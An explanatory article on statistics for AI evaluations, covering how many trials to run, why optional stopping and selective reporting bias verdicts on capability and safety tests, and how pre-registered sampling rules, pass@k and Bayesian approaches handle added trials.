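# Pre-registered rules for adding samples to AI evaluations

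## What an AI evaluation measures and why evaluators add trials

A pre-registered rule for adding samples is a written plan, dated before an AI evaluation begins. It states which results will lead the evaluator to run the model more times, how many more times, and how the evaluator will judge the enlarged data. Evaluators need such rules because a few runs often give a result too uncertain to act on. Running more is then reasonable, but deciding whether to continue based on the first results can bias the verdict. Statisticians were working on this problem by the Second World War, when Abraham Wald and his colleagues at Columbia University developed methods for sampling in stages for industrial quality control. Medical researchers later adopted these methods for clinical trials.

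### Tasks, repeats and trials

An evaluation consists of tasks and a way of scoring a model's work on them. A task may be an exam question, a bug in a program, or a simulated company network to break into. A trial is one scored run of a model on one task. A repeat, which some software calls an epoch, is a further trial of the same model on the same task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *Optimal stopping* that the sample size is the number of trials, which is the number of tasks times the number of runs per task. A hundred tasks with five runs each make 500 trials.

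Evaluators need to repeat trials because language models produce their output partly at random. The effect is large for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, and found that scores from a single run per task differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen. Runs of the same model on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and these small differences grew into different approaches to the problem. Some of the variation remained even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove random choice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour being tested.

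When each trial ends in a pass or a fail, the success rate is the share of trials passed and the failure rate is the share failed. The worrying result depends on the test. It is a success in an evaluation of hacking ability and a failure in a test of whether a model keeps a password secret.

### Sampling error and the 95% interval

In April 2026 AISI reported on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed the attack.

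The observed success rate is 30%. The true rate is the share of attempts that would succeed in an endless series under the same conditions, and nobody can observe it. Sampling error is the difference between the two rates that is due to chance. If the true rate is 30%, a batch of ten attempts yields exactly three successes only about 27% of the time. About 15% of batches contain one success or none, and another 15% contain five or more. An evaluator who drew one of those batches would report a success rate of 10% or less, or 50% or more, for the same model.

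A 95% interval gives a range of true rates that fit the data. For 3 successes in 10 trials, the exact interval runs from about 7% to 65% (calculated from AISI's counts, not published by AISI). If the true rate were at the lower end, only 2.5% of batches of ten would have three or more successes. If it were at the upper end, only 2.5% would have three or fewer. The 95% describes the method, which produces intervals that contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

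More trials narrow the range, but slowly. Thirty successes in 100 attempts would give an interval from about 21% to 40%. In Miller's formula, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of independent trials, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of p. Because n is under a square root, halving the width takes four times as many trials. The formula assumes a large sample. For 3 successes in 10 it gives roughly 2% to 58%, which is well away from the exact answer, so an evaluator should use the exact method for counts this small.

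All ten attempts were on one simulated network, so the interval applies only to that network. In its *New Report*, the US standards agency NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Repeating the same questions is not enough to estimate accuracy on that wider population.

### Three decisions and the errors they invite

How much uncertainty an evaluator can tolerate depends on how the result will be used. *Best Practice* (2026) therefore starts with the reason for the evaluation, before any choice of benchmark. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that includes AISI.

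Evaluators often need to decide whether a rate is above or below a threshold, and ten attempts can be enough. For example, they are enough to conclude that Mythos Preview finishes the network attack more than 5% of the time, because the whole interval from 7% to 65% lies above 5%. If the threshold is 50%, the same attempts leave the question open because 50% falls inside the interval.

Another question is which of two models is better. Shah (May 2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quoted AISI's result for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. If the two versions were equally capable and had nine successes in twenty attempts between them, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 37% of the time. Stronger evidence for the newer version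 comes from a second network, which it completed in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier version never completed.

Sometimes the evaluator needs to know how large a rate is, for instance to estimate how many attempts an attacker would have to pay for. A result of 3 in 10 is nearly useless for that, because the top of the interval is almost ten times the bottom.

A false positive is an untrue finding that the evaluator reports, and a false negative is a true finding that the evaluation misses. Suppose that an evaluator uses the password test to show that a model leaks the password in fewer than 10% of trials, and that the model clears (earns the favourable verdict) if 20 trials contain no leak. A model that leaks in exactly 10% of trials should not clear, but if the trials are independent, it does so with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. This is the false-positive rate at the threshold. A model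 with a leak rate of 1% should clear, and does so with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. This is the power of the test, the probability that the evaluation supports a claim when the claim is true by a stated margin. The other 18% is the false-negative rate.

These labels depend on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a model *has* a dangerous ability, missing that ability is a false negative, although the practical mistake is the same under either label. To avoid this confusion, a favourable verdict on a model that does not deserve it can be called a false clearance.

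When the decision is between two models, a false positive is a declared difference between equals, a false negative is a real difference that goes unnoticed, and power is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size. Small differences are expensive to detect. Miller works through a case in which an evaluator wants to catch a 3-point difference 80% of the time, with a 5% false-positive rate. The number of questions required is

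n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (1/9) / 0.03² ≈ 969,

where 1.96 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%, and 1/9 is an assumed variance for the difference between the two models' scores on a question. Agents raise the bill further. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in which detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of the whole set, and a 1-point gain about 36.

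An evaluator estimating a rate needs an interval that contains the true rate and is narrow enough to use. False positives and power do not apply directly, because the estimate involves no verdict. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) treats the interval's width as a target that the evaluator picks beforehand, such as no more than 5 percentage points.

### Why evaluators start small

A thousand trials of a multiple-choice question cost little, but the same number of agent trials may be unaffordable, since each step of a long task requires at least one more call to the model. *EarlyEval* (2026) collected measured costs from a public leaderboard and found that one pass over SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars, while one pass over a related benchmark with longer tasks cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. Harder tasks cost even more. The research organisation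 Epoch AI allows each model $300 and 72 hours per problem on a set of 68 unsolved mathematical problems, and its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts a single run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with one attempt per problem, at roughly $20,000. Ten attempts per problem at the same price would cost about $200,000.

Shortening trials is a poor way to save. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models between 5 million and 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per run. They found that tight limits can understate what a model can do, and do so more for newer models. An evaluator with a fixed budget must therefore choose between many short trials, which may miss the ability, and a few long ones. McFadyen and colleagues ran five trials per task. On the 32-step network, AISI gave several older models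 15 attempts of up to 10 million tokens but only 5 of up to 100 million. Five failures in five attempts are still compatible with a true success rate as high as 52%.

So evaluators ration repeat runs. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which running every combination of benchmark, agent and method three times would have taken 96 runs and cost about $7,500. The researchers ran the baselines three times each and repeated 9 of the 24 other combinations, including two that had shown borderline effects in a single run. They ran the remaining 15 once each.

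Starting with a few trials and adding more where the result is unclear is efficient. But it also means that someone who has seen an ambiguous first result, and who often has a view about what the answer should be, decides whether to collect more data.

### A written rule and repeated running

Two evaluators run the password test on the same model, and each sees one leak in the first 20 trials.

The first evaluator had written down a rule in advance. The model passes if the first 20 trials contain no leaks, and does not pass if they contain two or more. If they contain exactly one, the evaluator runs 40 more trials, and the model passes only if none of those 40 contains a leak. The evaluator runs the 40, applies the rule, and reports all 60 trials whatever the result.

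The second evaluator has not written down a rule in advance. The transcript of the leak looks a little odd, as transcripts of failures often do, so the evaluator thinks it fair to run another batch of 20. That batch also contains one leak. A third batch contains none, and the evaluator stops and reports that the model went 20 trials without a leak. Both evaluators run 60 trials, but the second would stop only after a batch with no leaks, so a model that leaks in 10% of trials gets another 12% chance of passing with each new batch.

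The second evaluator made two separate mistakes. The first was optional stopping, which means deciding whether to continue after seeing the results without allowing for that decision in the analysis. This would have distorted the verdict even if the report had listed all three batches. The second was leaving out the first two batches, which is selective reporting, or publishing some results and withholding others because of how they came out. Selective reporting is easy in agent evaluations. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) ran models several times on the same office-software tasks and found that a model with variable scores may look strong or weak depending on which run one selects. Costs can be reported selectively too. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) points out that a published budget may cover only the run that produced the result and not the abandoned ones.

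Pre-registration protected the first evaluator. It is a dated, unalterable record of the design and analysis, made before the data exist. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls pre-registration best practice for AI evaluations. In its version, evaluators also document, review and approve the experiments, and draft the reports of results, before they start setting up access to the model.

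Adding trials outside the plan is legitimate as long as readers can tell them apart from the planned ones. In the official run on the 68 mathematical problems, GPT-6 Astra solved two, a score of 3%. Epoch AI then made many further attempts, with larger budgets and varied set-ups, and the model solved three more problems. It solved one of these in 2 of 4 attempts and each of the other two in 1 of 3. Counting every problem solved at least once would have raised the score to 7%. Epoch AI left the score at 3%, published the extra attempts in a separate table, and disclosed that all attempts together had cost over $220,000.

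## How running trials until a result clears misleads

Epoch AI kept extra attempts apart from the official run, but not every evaluator does. Some discard a disappointing batch and run a new one, some add new trials to the old ones and test the total again, and some add trials only when the first result is unwelcome. These practices distort results by different amounts, which can be calculated using simple examples.

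### Rerunning a batch and reporting the clean one

In the password test, a model that leaks in 10% of trials has a 12.2% chance (0.9²⁰) of a clean batch of 20. Suppose the evaluator runs up to five batches and reports only a clean one. The model then fails to clear only if all five batches contain a leak, which has a probability of (1 − 0.9²⁰)⁵, or 52.3%, if the batches are independent. The model therefore has a 47.7% chance of clearing, about four times its chance with a single batch.

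The same calculation gives the chance of clearing for other leak rates and other degrees of persistence:

| Batches the evaluator is willing to run | Model leaks in 5% of trials | Model leaks in 10% | Model leaks in 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.8% | 12.2% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 58.8% | 22.8% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 73.6% | 32.2% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 89.1% | 47.7% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 98.8% | 72.6% | 10.9% |

A model with a 5% leak rate is below the 10% threshold and should clear, but it fails a single batch 64% of the time. This helps explain why a rerun seems fair to someone who believes the model is good. Reruns do help good models clear, but they also help bad ones clear, and a clean batch looks the same from either.

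Rerunning batches until one is clean also takes few trials. The model with a 10% leak rate needs an average of 8.2 batches, or 164 trials, to get a clean one. If the evaluator abandons each batch at its first leak, the average falls to about 72 trials. Discarding single leaks as technical faults does the same thing less visibly.

The reported rate is wrong as well as the verdict. The report gives 0 leaks in 20 trials, or 0%. If the fifth batch was the first clean one, the five batches together contained about 9 leaks in 100 trials on average, close to the true rate. An interval calculated from the clean batch does not correct this. The exact 95% interval for 0 leaks in 20 trials runs from 0% to about 17%, so it excludes the true rate whenever a model with a 20% leak rate clears. The chance of that rises from 1% with one batch to 11% with up to ten.

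### The winner's curse in scores

When the result is a score, the equivalent is to run the evaluation several times and report the best run. The best of several noisy estimates is too high on average, which statisticians call the winner's curse. If the runs differ only by chance, the best of 4 exceeds the true score by about 1.03 standard errors on average, and the best of 16 by about 1.77. If each run has 100 independent trials and the true success rate is 50%, one standard error is 5 percentage points, so the best of 4 runs averages about 55% and the best of 16 about 59%. An evaluator who wanted a low score could report the worst of 4, which averages about 45%.

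Results can vary enough between runs to reverse a conclusion. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested methods for improving models by training them on their own output. One method, based on majority voting, raised accuracy by 4.0 points with one random seed (the number that sets the random choices in a run) and lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0 points with two others. Anyone who published only the first seed would have reported an improvement. Registering a run in advance prevents evaluators from choosing a lucky one, but its result can still be high by chance. The registered run in *CleanScore* (2026) gave an effect of 23.8 points. Three seeds added later showed that this was the highest of four results, which had a mean of 20.4. The paper kept the registered figure and gave the mean and range beside it, which is better than publishing only the highest result.

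Leaderboards offer more room for choice, because a developer can submit several versions of a model. *Chatbot Arena* ranks models by the votes of people who compare their answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. In its simulation, testing 10 versions raised the highest score by about 100 points. Some of this advantage may reflect real differences in quality between versions. But the study also included test submissions to the site, and it concluded that submitting several times can bring an advantage even when the underlying models are identical.

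Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how far the selected version's score differs from its true score. In their experiments, a language model rewrites its own instructions. In each round it writes four new versions, the system scores them on the same small selection set of questions, and the best version replaces the current one if it scores higher. Hu and Tang measured the true gain on 600 held-out questions.

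The pre-registered part of the study covered four combinations of model and task, with eight seeds each. With 16 selection questions, the final score on those questions exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. The reduction was significant in three of the four combinations and narrowly missed significance in the fourth (p = 0.058). In that fourth combination, where the task was to sort bank customers' queries, the score on the 16 selection questions rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

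These experiments differ from reruns of a single model because the rewritten instructions differ in quality. On a question-sorting task, a small model gained 13.7 held-out points with 16 selection questions and 24.2 with 256. Keeping the best version can therefore be a sensible way to search, but its winning score is a poor measure of the improvement. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and current instructions on 64 questions never used for selection removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. They studied only instructions and did not test agents. Their model predicts a larger winner's curse when a system's random variation adds noise to each candidate's score.

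### Adding trials and testing again

An evaluator who keeps all the data can still get a misleading result by testing it repeatedly. Suppose two models are equally good and the evaluator tests the difference between them at the 5% level. A single test gives a false positive 5% of the time. If the result is not significant, the evaluator adds more trials to the earlier ones and tests the total at 5% again, stopping as soon as a test is significant. Each test is called a look, and each additional look increases the overall chance of a false positive.

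The statisticians Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated the effect in 1969. SISCER's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of course slides from the University of Washington, gives the false-positive rates for evenly spaced looks. For comparison, it also gives the rates for independent tests, which would apply if the evaluator threw away the old data before each new test:

| Number of tests at the 5% level | All data so far, evenly spaced looks | Fresh data each time |
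|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 64.2% |

Accumulating the data raises the error rate less than starting afresh because successive tests share most of their data. A test that includes 90 old trials and 10 new ones will usually agree with the test before it. Even so, looking at the data ten times nearly quadruples the error rate. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) credits McPherson's two-page note in a medical journal with presenting this figure to clinicians in a form they could easily use.

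The same problem occurs with pass/fail data. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli’s* (2014), a blog post, simulated running a significance test after every observation when the true rate is 50%. This is equivalent to an AI evaluation in which a judge picks the better of two answers and the two models are equally good. The simulation produced a false positive in about 10% of cases by 20 trials, 17% by 50 and 23% by 100. These false positives also overstate the difference between the models. To be significant after 20 trials, one model must have won at least 15, so the evaluator would report a win rate of at least 75% for a model that is no better than its rival.

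With no limit on the number of looks, a significant result becomes certain. This is easiest to see when each new batch is much larger than all the earlier data combined, as in SISCER's example of looks after 10 and after 10,000 observations. The ten shared observations hardly matter, so the two tests are almost independent and the chance of at least one false positive is about 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. After k looks spaced this way, the chance of having avoided a false positive is about 0.95ᵏ, which falls towards zero as k grows. An evaluator who looks more often still makes all of these looks, so the extra ones cannot lower the risk.

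Repeated testing at an unadjusted threshold eventually makes a false positive certain, but only after a very large number of looks. Lakens, in *Sequential Analysis*, cites false-positive rates of 37.4% after 100 evenly spaced looks and 53.0% after 1,000. The first few looks matter most in practice because each adds more error than later ones. Lakens uses the term optional stopping only for repeated tests at an unadjusted threshold. Evaluators can look repeatedly and keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% if they use a stricter, corrected threshold at each look.

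### Flexible stopping in psychology

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed psychologists how much this matters. They simulated 15,000 experiments in which two groups did not differ. The researcher in each experiment collected 20 observations per group and tested the difference at the 5% level. If the result was not significant, the researcher added 10 observations per group and tested once more. This produced false positives in 7.7% of experiments. The rate is a little below the 8.3% in the table because the second test reused the data from the first, which made up two thirds of its sample. When the researcher started with 10 observations per group and tested after every addition up to 50, the rate was 22%.

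Researchers can also combine flexible stopping with other choices. Simmons and colleagues let the researcher choose between two outcome measures, adjust for gender, drop one of three conditions, and extend the sample. With all four options available, 60.7% of experiments found an effect that did not exist.

They then ran a real experiment to show what such a finding looks like in print. Students listened to a song and gave their birth dates. Those who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were almost a year and a half younger than those who heard a control song, with p = 0.040. The first version of the report, in which every statement was true, described 20 students and an adjustment for their fathers' ages. The full version reported 34 students, a third song, a long list of other questions, and an analysis after roughly every 10 participants. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages,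 the difference was not significant (p = 0.33).

Simmons and colleagues attributed such results to ambiguity and the desire for a finding, without assuming bad faith. They cited a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to using interim results to decide when to stop collecting data. They also asked researchers to collect at least 20 observations per group, partly because very small samples are often a sign that someone stopped early. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) later called that minimum "comically low", too small to detect that men are heavier than women.

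The winner's curse study openly reports an extension of this kind. In a follow-up with a newer model, Hu and Tang planned four seeds and compared selection sets of 16 and 256 questions on two tasks. The larger set reduced the excess in the selection score by 9.4 and 2.8 points, but neither reduction was significant (p = 0.12 and 0.69). They then ran four more seeds, and the combined p-values were 0.010 and 0.033. They described the combined values as exploratory because they had decided to extend after seeing the first results and had settled how to combine the two stages only after running both.

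Some statisticians deny that looking at data early weakens the evidence. In his review of Armitage's book *Sequential Medical Trials*, Anscombe (1963) argued that error rates are the wrong basis for interpreting an experiment. He preferred to judge the data by their likelihood, meaning how probable they are under each possible true rate. The likelihood of 2 leaks in 60 trials does not depend on why the evaluator stopped at 60.

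This argument works only for an evaluator who reports everything. The evaluator who ran three batches of the password test saw 2 leaks in 60 trials. Those data are about 2.5 times as probable if the model leaks in 1% of trials as if it leaks in 10%. The clean batch alone gives a ratio of 6.7, so leaving out the first two batches exaggerates the evidence for the lower leak rate by Anscombe's standard too. An organisation that clears many models also has a practical reason to care about error rates, because they determine how many bad models it will let through.

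### Extending only the unwelcome results

An evaluator can bias a result without discarding a trial or running a significance test. Suppose an evaluator hopes for a low figure from the model that leaks in 10% of trials. If the first 20 trials contain at most one leak, the evaluator stops and reports the rate. Otherwise, the evaluator runs another 20 and reports the rate over all 40. Over many such evaluations, the reported rate averages 8.7%.

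Another evaluator, hoping for a high rate, stops if the first 20 trials contain three or more leaks and otherwise runs 20 more. The reported rate then averages 11.3%. Both evaluators test the same model and disclose every trial.

The bias arises because the evaluator reports a welcome first batch alone but averages an unwelcome one with new trials. Let X be the number of leaks in the first 20 trials, which averages 2. If the evaluator stops, the reported rate is off by (X − 2)/20. If the evaluator continues, the error is only (X − 2)/40 on average, because the new trials are unbiased. The errors would cancel if first batches had the same weight in both cases. Here the batches that end the evaluation have twice the weight, so the average reported rate shifts in their direction by 1.3 percentage points. Pooling the leaks and trials from all evaluations would still give 10%, because longer evaluations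 would then count for more.

The verdict is also less reliable. Suppose the model clears if its observed leak rate is 5% or lower. It then has a 39% chance of clearing in a fixed batch of 20 trials, 22% in a fixed batch of 40, and 43% under the first evaluator's practice. The first evaluator's extra trials therefore make a false clearance more likely than it would have been without them.

The direction of the bias depends on what the evaluator hopes to find. A developer who wants a high benchmark score will be inclined to extend or rerun tests with low scores, while one who wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability will be inclined to do the same with tests where the model succeeds. If a model completes an attack in 30% of attempts, five attempts will all fail about 17% of the time. If the developer can run up to three batches of five and choose which one to report, the chance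 of getting a batch with no successes rises to 42%.

Critics of a model can make the same mistake. A researcher looking for a striking failure may keep running a scenario until the model does something alarming. If the behaviour occurs in 1% of trials, 300 trials will produce at least one example 95% of the time. The example is real and may be worth publishing, but a reader who sees the transcript without the number of trials cannot tell whether the behaviour is rare or common.

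Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that AI experiments are unusually exposed to this kind of searching. Recruiting more human participants takes time and money, while another run of a model can take seconds and cost pennies, and readers of the published paper can't see the abandoned runs. To show how much freedom this gives researchers, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Across 2,430 reasonable versions of the experiment, the results ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. The versions differed in model, prompt and other settings, so the spread reflects real differences as well as chance. Evaluators still have a financial reason to limit reruns when agent trials are expensive, but not when the trial is a short password test.

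### When success within k attempts is the question

Repeated attempts are legitimate when the evaluator set out to measure success within a stated number of attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. It suits situations where an attacker can keep trying until a break-in works, or where a mathematician has software that can check proofs, because failed attempts do little harm and the software can identify a correct one.

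An evaluator can estimate pass@k from a larger set of attempts. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula for one task,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where n is the number of attempts, c is the number that succeeded, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain no success. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Of the 252 possible groups of five attempts, 21 contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 91.7%. The estimate of pass@1 from the same data is 30%. Ten attempts leave pass@5 very uncertain. If the true success rate per attempt lies between 7% and 65%, pass@5 lies between about 29% and more than 99%.

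A pass@k score means little without k. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds in 10% of single attempts has a pass@5 of 41%, which looks better than another model's pass@1 of 30%. *CAM-Bench* (2026), a test of mathematical proofs that a computer can check, uses k = 32 as its main setting and also reports results for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 attempts. An attempt there can be a further turn in which the model repairs its earlier proof, so the attempts are not independent and pass@k cannot be calculated from the single-attempt success rate in this way. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO* warns that a very large k rewards flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer by chance. It stops at 32, while *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) stops at 8 to limit the cost.

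Safeguards should usually be judged by whether every attempt succeeds, which *From Reasoning to Code* (2025) reports as pass^k, alongside pass@k. The password test applies this standard by requiring all 20 trials to be free of leaks. An evaluator who runs the test up to five times, stopping at the first pass, requires only one clean batch of 20. Disclosing that rule would make the report honest, but a model that leaks in 10% of trials would still pass 47.7% of the time.

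## What fixing the rule in advance protects against, and what it does not

Fixing a rule in advance lets the evaluator and the reader work out how often it will give a wrong verdict, and it stops the evaluator from changing the rule once results arrive. It does not make the rule a good one. For example, passing a model as soon as one of five batches is clean is a poor test even if the evaluator announces it beforehand.

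### Counting over every path

A written rule limits the ways in which an evaluation can unfold. The first evaluator of the password test planned 20 trials, and 40 more only if exactly one of the 20 leaked. That rule allows four paths, and the leak rate determines the probability of each:

| First 20 trials | Next 40 trials | Verdict | Model leaks in 10% of trials | Model leaks in 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
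| No leak | Not run | Clears | 12.2% | 81.8% |
| One leak | No leak | Clears | 0.4% | 11.1% |
| One leak | At least one leak | Does not clear | 26.6% | 5.5% |
| Two or more leaks | Not run | Does not clear | 60.8% | 1.7% |

Across both paths, the model with the 10% leak rate has a 12.6% chance of clearing, and the model with the 1% rate has a 92.8% chance. With a single batch of 20, those chances would have been 12.2% and 81.8%. The second stage therefore clears many good models that a single batch would not have cleared, but few such bad ones, and the evaluator knows this before running a trial. Models that leak more than 10% of the time clear less often, so 12.6% is the highest false-clearance rate for any model at or above the threshold.

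Nobody can draw up such a table for an evaluator who had no rule and stopped after a clean third batch, because the chance of a false clearance depends on how many batches they would have run before giving up. The same is true if an evaluator without a rule stops after a clean first batch. The data look the same as those from a planned single batch, but the error rate depends on what the evaluator would have done after a leak, which they may not know.

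The rule also prevents the evaluator from choosing when to stop. After one leak the evaluator must run the 40 extra trials, and after two leaks the evaluation is over, however odd the transcripts look. The evaluator has to report whichever path occurs, and a reader who has the plan can check the report against it. For example, the reader could tell that a report of only 40 clean trials had left out the first 20, because the evaluator runs those 40 only after a leak in the first 20.

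These protections depend on fixing the plan before the results exist. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compared two ways of giving a language model access to research papers. The researchers had committed to waiting until the registry accepted their plan before starting the test runs, but one run began 77 minutes before the registration timestamp and finished 13 minutes after it. They disclosed this and acknowledged that they might have glimpsed the output. The lapse weakens the study less than it could have, because the first scores appeared 44 minutes after registration, so nobody could have fitted the decision thresholds to them.

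Registration makes departures from the plan visible, but it does not prevent them. The plan for *When the harness decides success* (2026), a study of AI agents, included a second run of every agent configuration on every game. After a review of costs, and with some results already known, the researchers dropped the second runs and several other parts of the study. They recorded the change in a dated amendment and acknowledged that it left the study with less statistical power than they had aimed for. Without the original plan, readers would have assumed that one run per game was the intended design.

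### Commitment without correction

Suppose an evaluator registers a plan to compare two models on 100 tasks, test the difference at the 5% level and, if it is not significant, add 100 tasks and test all 200 at 5% again. Even if the evaluator follows the plan exactly and reports everything, it produces a false positive about 8% of the time when the models are equally good. Registering the plan does not change this rate, which Sanborn and Hills (2014) also give in *The frequentist implications of optional stopping on Bayesian hypothesis tests*.

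This evaluator has fixed the paths in advance, which makes the error rate knowable, but has not corrected it. Correcting it means making the thresholds stricter until the error rate over all the paths falls to the intended level. With two evenly spaced looks, testing at about 2.9% each time brings the total back to 5%.

Correcting the significance threshold for repeated looks at the data works only if the evaluator commits to the number of looks in advance. The 2.9% threshold is calculated for exactly two looks. If the evaluator takes an unplanned third look at the same threshold, the false positive rate rises above 5% again, and a reader who sees only the final report cannot tell how many looks the evaluator was prepared to take.

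An evaluator may also legitimately accept an 8% error rate and leave the thresholds alone, if the plan and the report both state that rate. It is a mistake to register two tests at 5% each and then describe the result as significant at the 5% level, as if there had been only one test.

### Stopping early without a positive claim

An early look needs no correction if the evaluator can use it only to refuse clearance and the final criterion stays the same. Suppose the plan is to run 60 trials of the password test and clear the model if it leaks in at most two. A model that leaks in 10% of trials then clears 5.3% of the time. Adding a look after 20 trials, at which the evaluator may end the evaluation by refusing clearance but may not grant it, cannot raise that rate.

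To clear, a model must now survive the look and also have at most two leaks in the full 60 trials. Every series of trials that meets both conditions meets the second one, so

P(survives the look and passes the final test) ≤ P(passes the final test).

The extra look can't raise the false-clearance rate. If the evaluator stops whenever the first 20 trials contain two or more leaks, the rate falls slightly, from 5.3% to 4.9%, and the model with the 10% leak rate uses an average of 36 trials instead of 60. Good models are cleared slightly less often. A model with a 1% leak rate clears 96.7% of the time instead of 97.8%, because a few such models leak twice in the first 20 trials and would not have leaked again.

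Clinical trialists call this stopping for futility. The inequality holds whatever the evaluator's reason for giving up, because giving up can't turn a failing series into a passing one. But it holds only if the evaluator fixes the full sample size and the final criterion beforehand. Giving up and then starting a new series gives the model a second chance to pass. Relaxing the final criterion to make up for good models rejected at the interim look creates a different test, and the evaluator must recalculate the error rate.

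The exception also covers only one claim. If an evaluation is meant to show that a model *can* complete a network attack, stopping after five failures cannot lead to a false claim that it can. But reporting that the model lacks the ability is a separate claim with its own error rate, because a capable model can fail five times in a row by chance. Safety evaluators need to be careful about this because readers easily take "we stopped after finding nothing" as reassurance.

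### The Bayesian dispute over stopping rules

The calculations so far measure how often a rule would go wrong if many evaluators used it. Many Bayesian statisticians agree with Anscombe that this is the wrong way to judge a rule.

A Bayesian starts with prior odds, which express how much more plausible one hypothesis is than another before the data arrive. Multiplying them by the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other, gives the posterior odds. If the hypotheses are that the model leaks in 1% of trials and that it leaks in 10%, each clean trial multiplies the odds in favour of 1% by 0.99/0.9, or 1.1, and each leak multiplies them by 0.01/0.1, or 0.1. Two leaks in 60 trials therefore give a Bayes factor of 0.1² × 1.1⁵⁸, or about 2.5, whatever the evaluator's reason for stopping at 60.

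Rouder (2014) tested this view by simulation in *Optional stopping*. He generated 20,000 experiments in which an effect was absent and 20,000 in which it had a fixed size, each with ten observations, and calculated the posterior odds from equal prior odds. He then collected the experiments whose odds were about 3.5 to 1 against the effect. Of these, 3,072 came from the group without an effect and 858 from the group with one, a ratio of 3.6 to 1, which is close to the calculated odds. The calculated odds still matched the true proportions when he let each experiment continue until the odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction or the sample reached 25.

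Rouder showed that optional stopping raises the false positive rate of significance tests. When he stopped experiments as soon as p fell below 0.05, with a limit of 25 observations, about 11.5% of those without an effect produced a false positive. He argues that posterior odds measure how plausible each hypothesis is given the data, not how often a procedure would err if one hypothesis were true.

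Sanborn and Hills accept that the Bayesian interpretation does not depend on the stopping rule, but they worry that an experimenter can still use the rule to make a favourable result more likely. Rouder reproduced the effect with two hypotheses, a small positive effect and an equally small negative one, when the true effect was zero. Sampling stopped when the odds favoured the positive effect by 10 to 1, or after 80 observations. Under this rule, odds of 10 to 1 for the positive effect were twice as likely as odds of 10 to 1 for the negative effect. Rouder replied that both hypotheses were false, so the odds between them were uninformative. This is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but an evaluator often doesn't know whether the true rate is close to either of the rates being compared.

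de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, attacked a different assumption. In Rouder's simulations, nature draws the true effect from the same distribution that the analyst uses as a prior. This makes sense if the prior expresses what the analyst really believes. Most analysts instead use default priors, which statisticians chose for mathematical convenience or good general behaviour. One popular default, applied to the height of maize, gives a new fertiliser a better than one in twenty chance of adding six metres.

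De Heide and Grünwald repeated the simulations with the true effect fixed at a plausible value. With a fixed sample of ten, the posterior odds were still roughly right. When the simulated researcher could stop once the odds reached 10 to 1, the odds at early stops substantially overstated the evidence. A default test for comparing two proportions, such as two models' pass rates, did worse. Its odds were approximately right with a fixed 100 observations per group, but not even approximately right under optional stopping.

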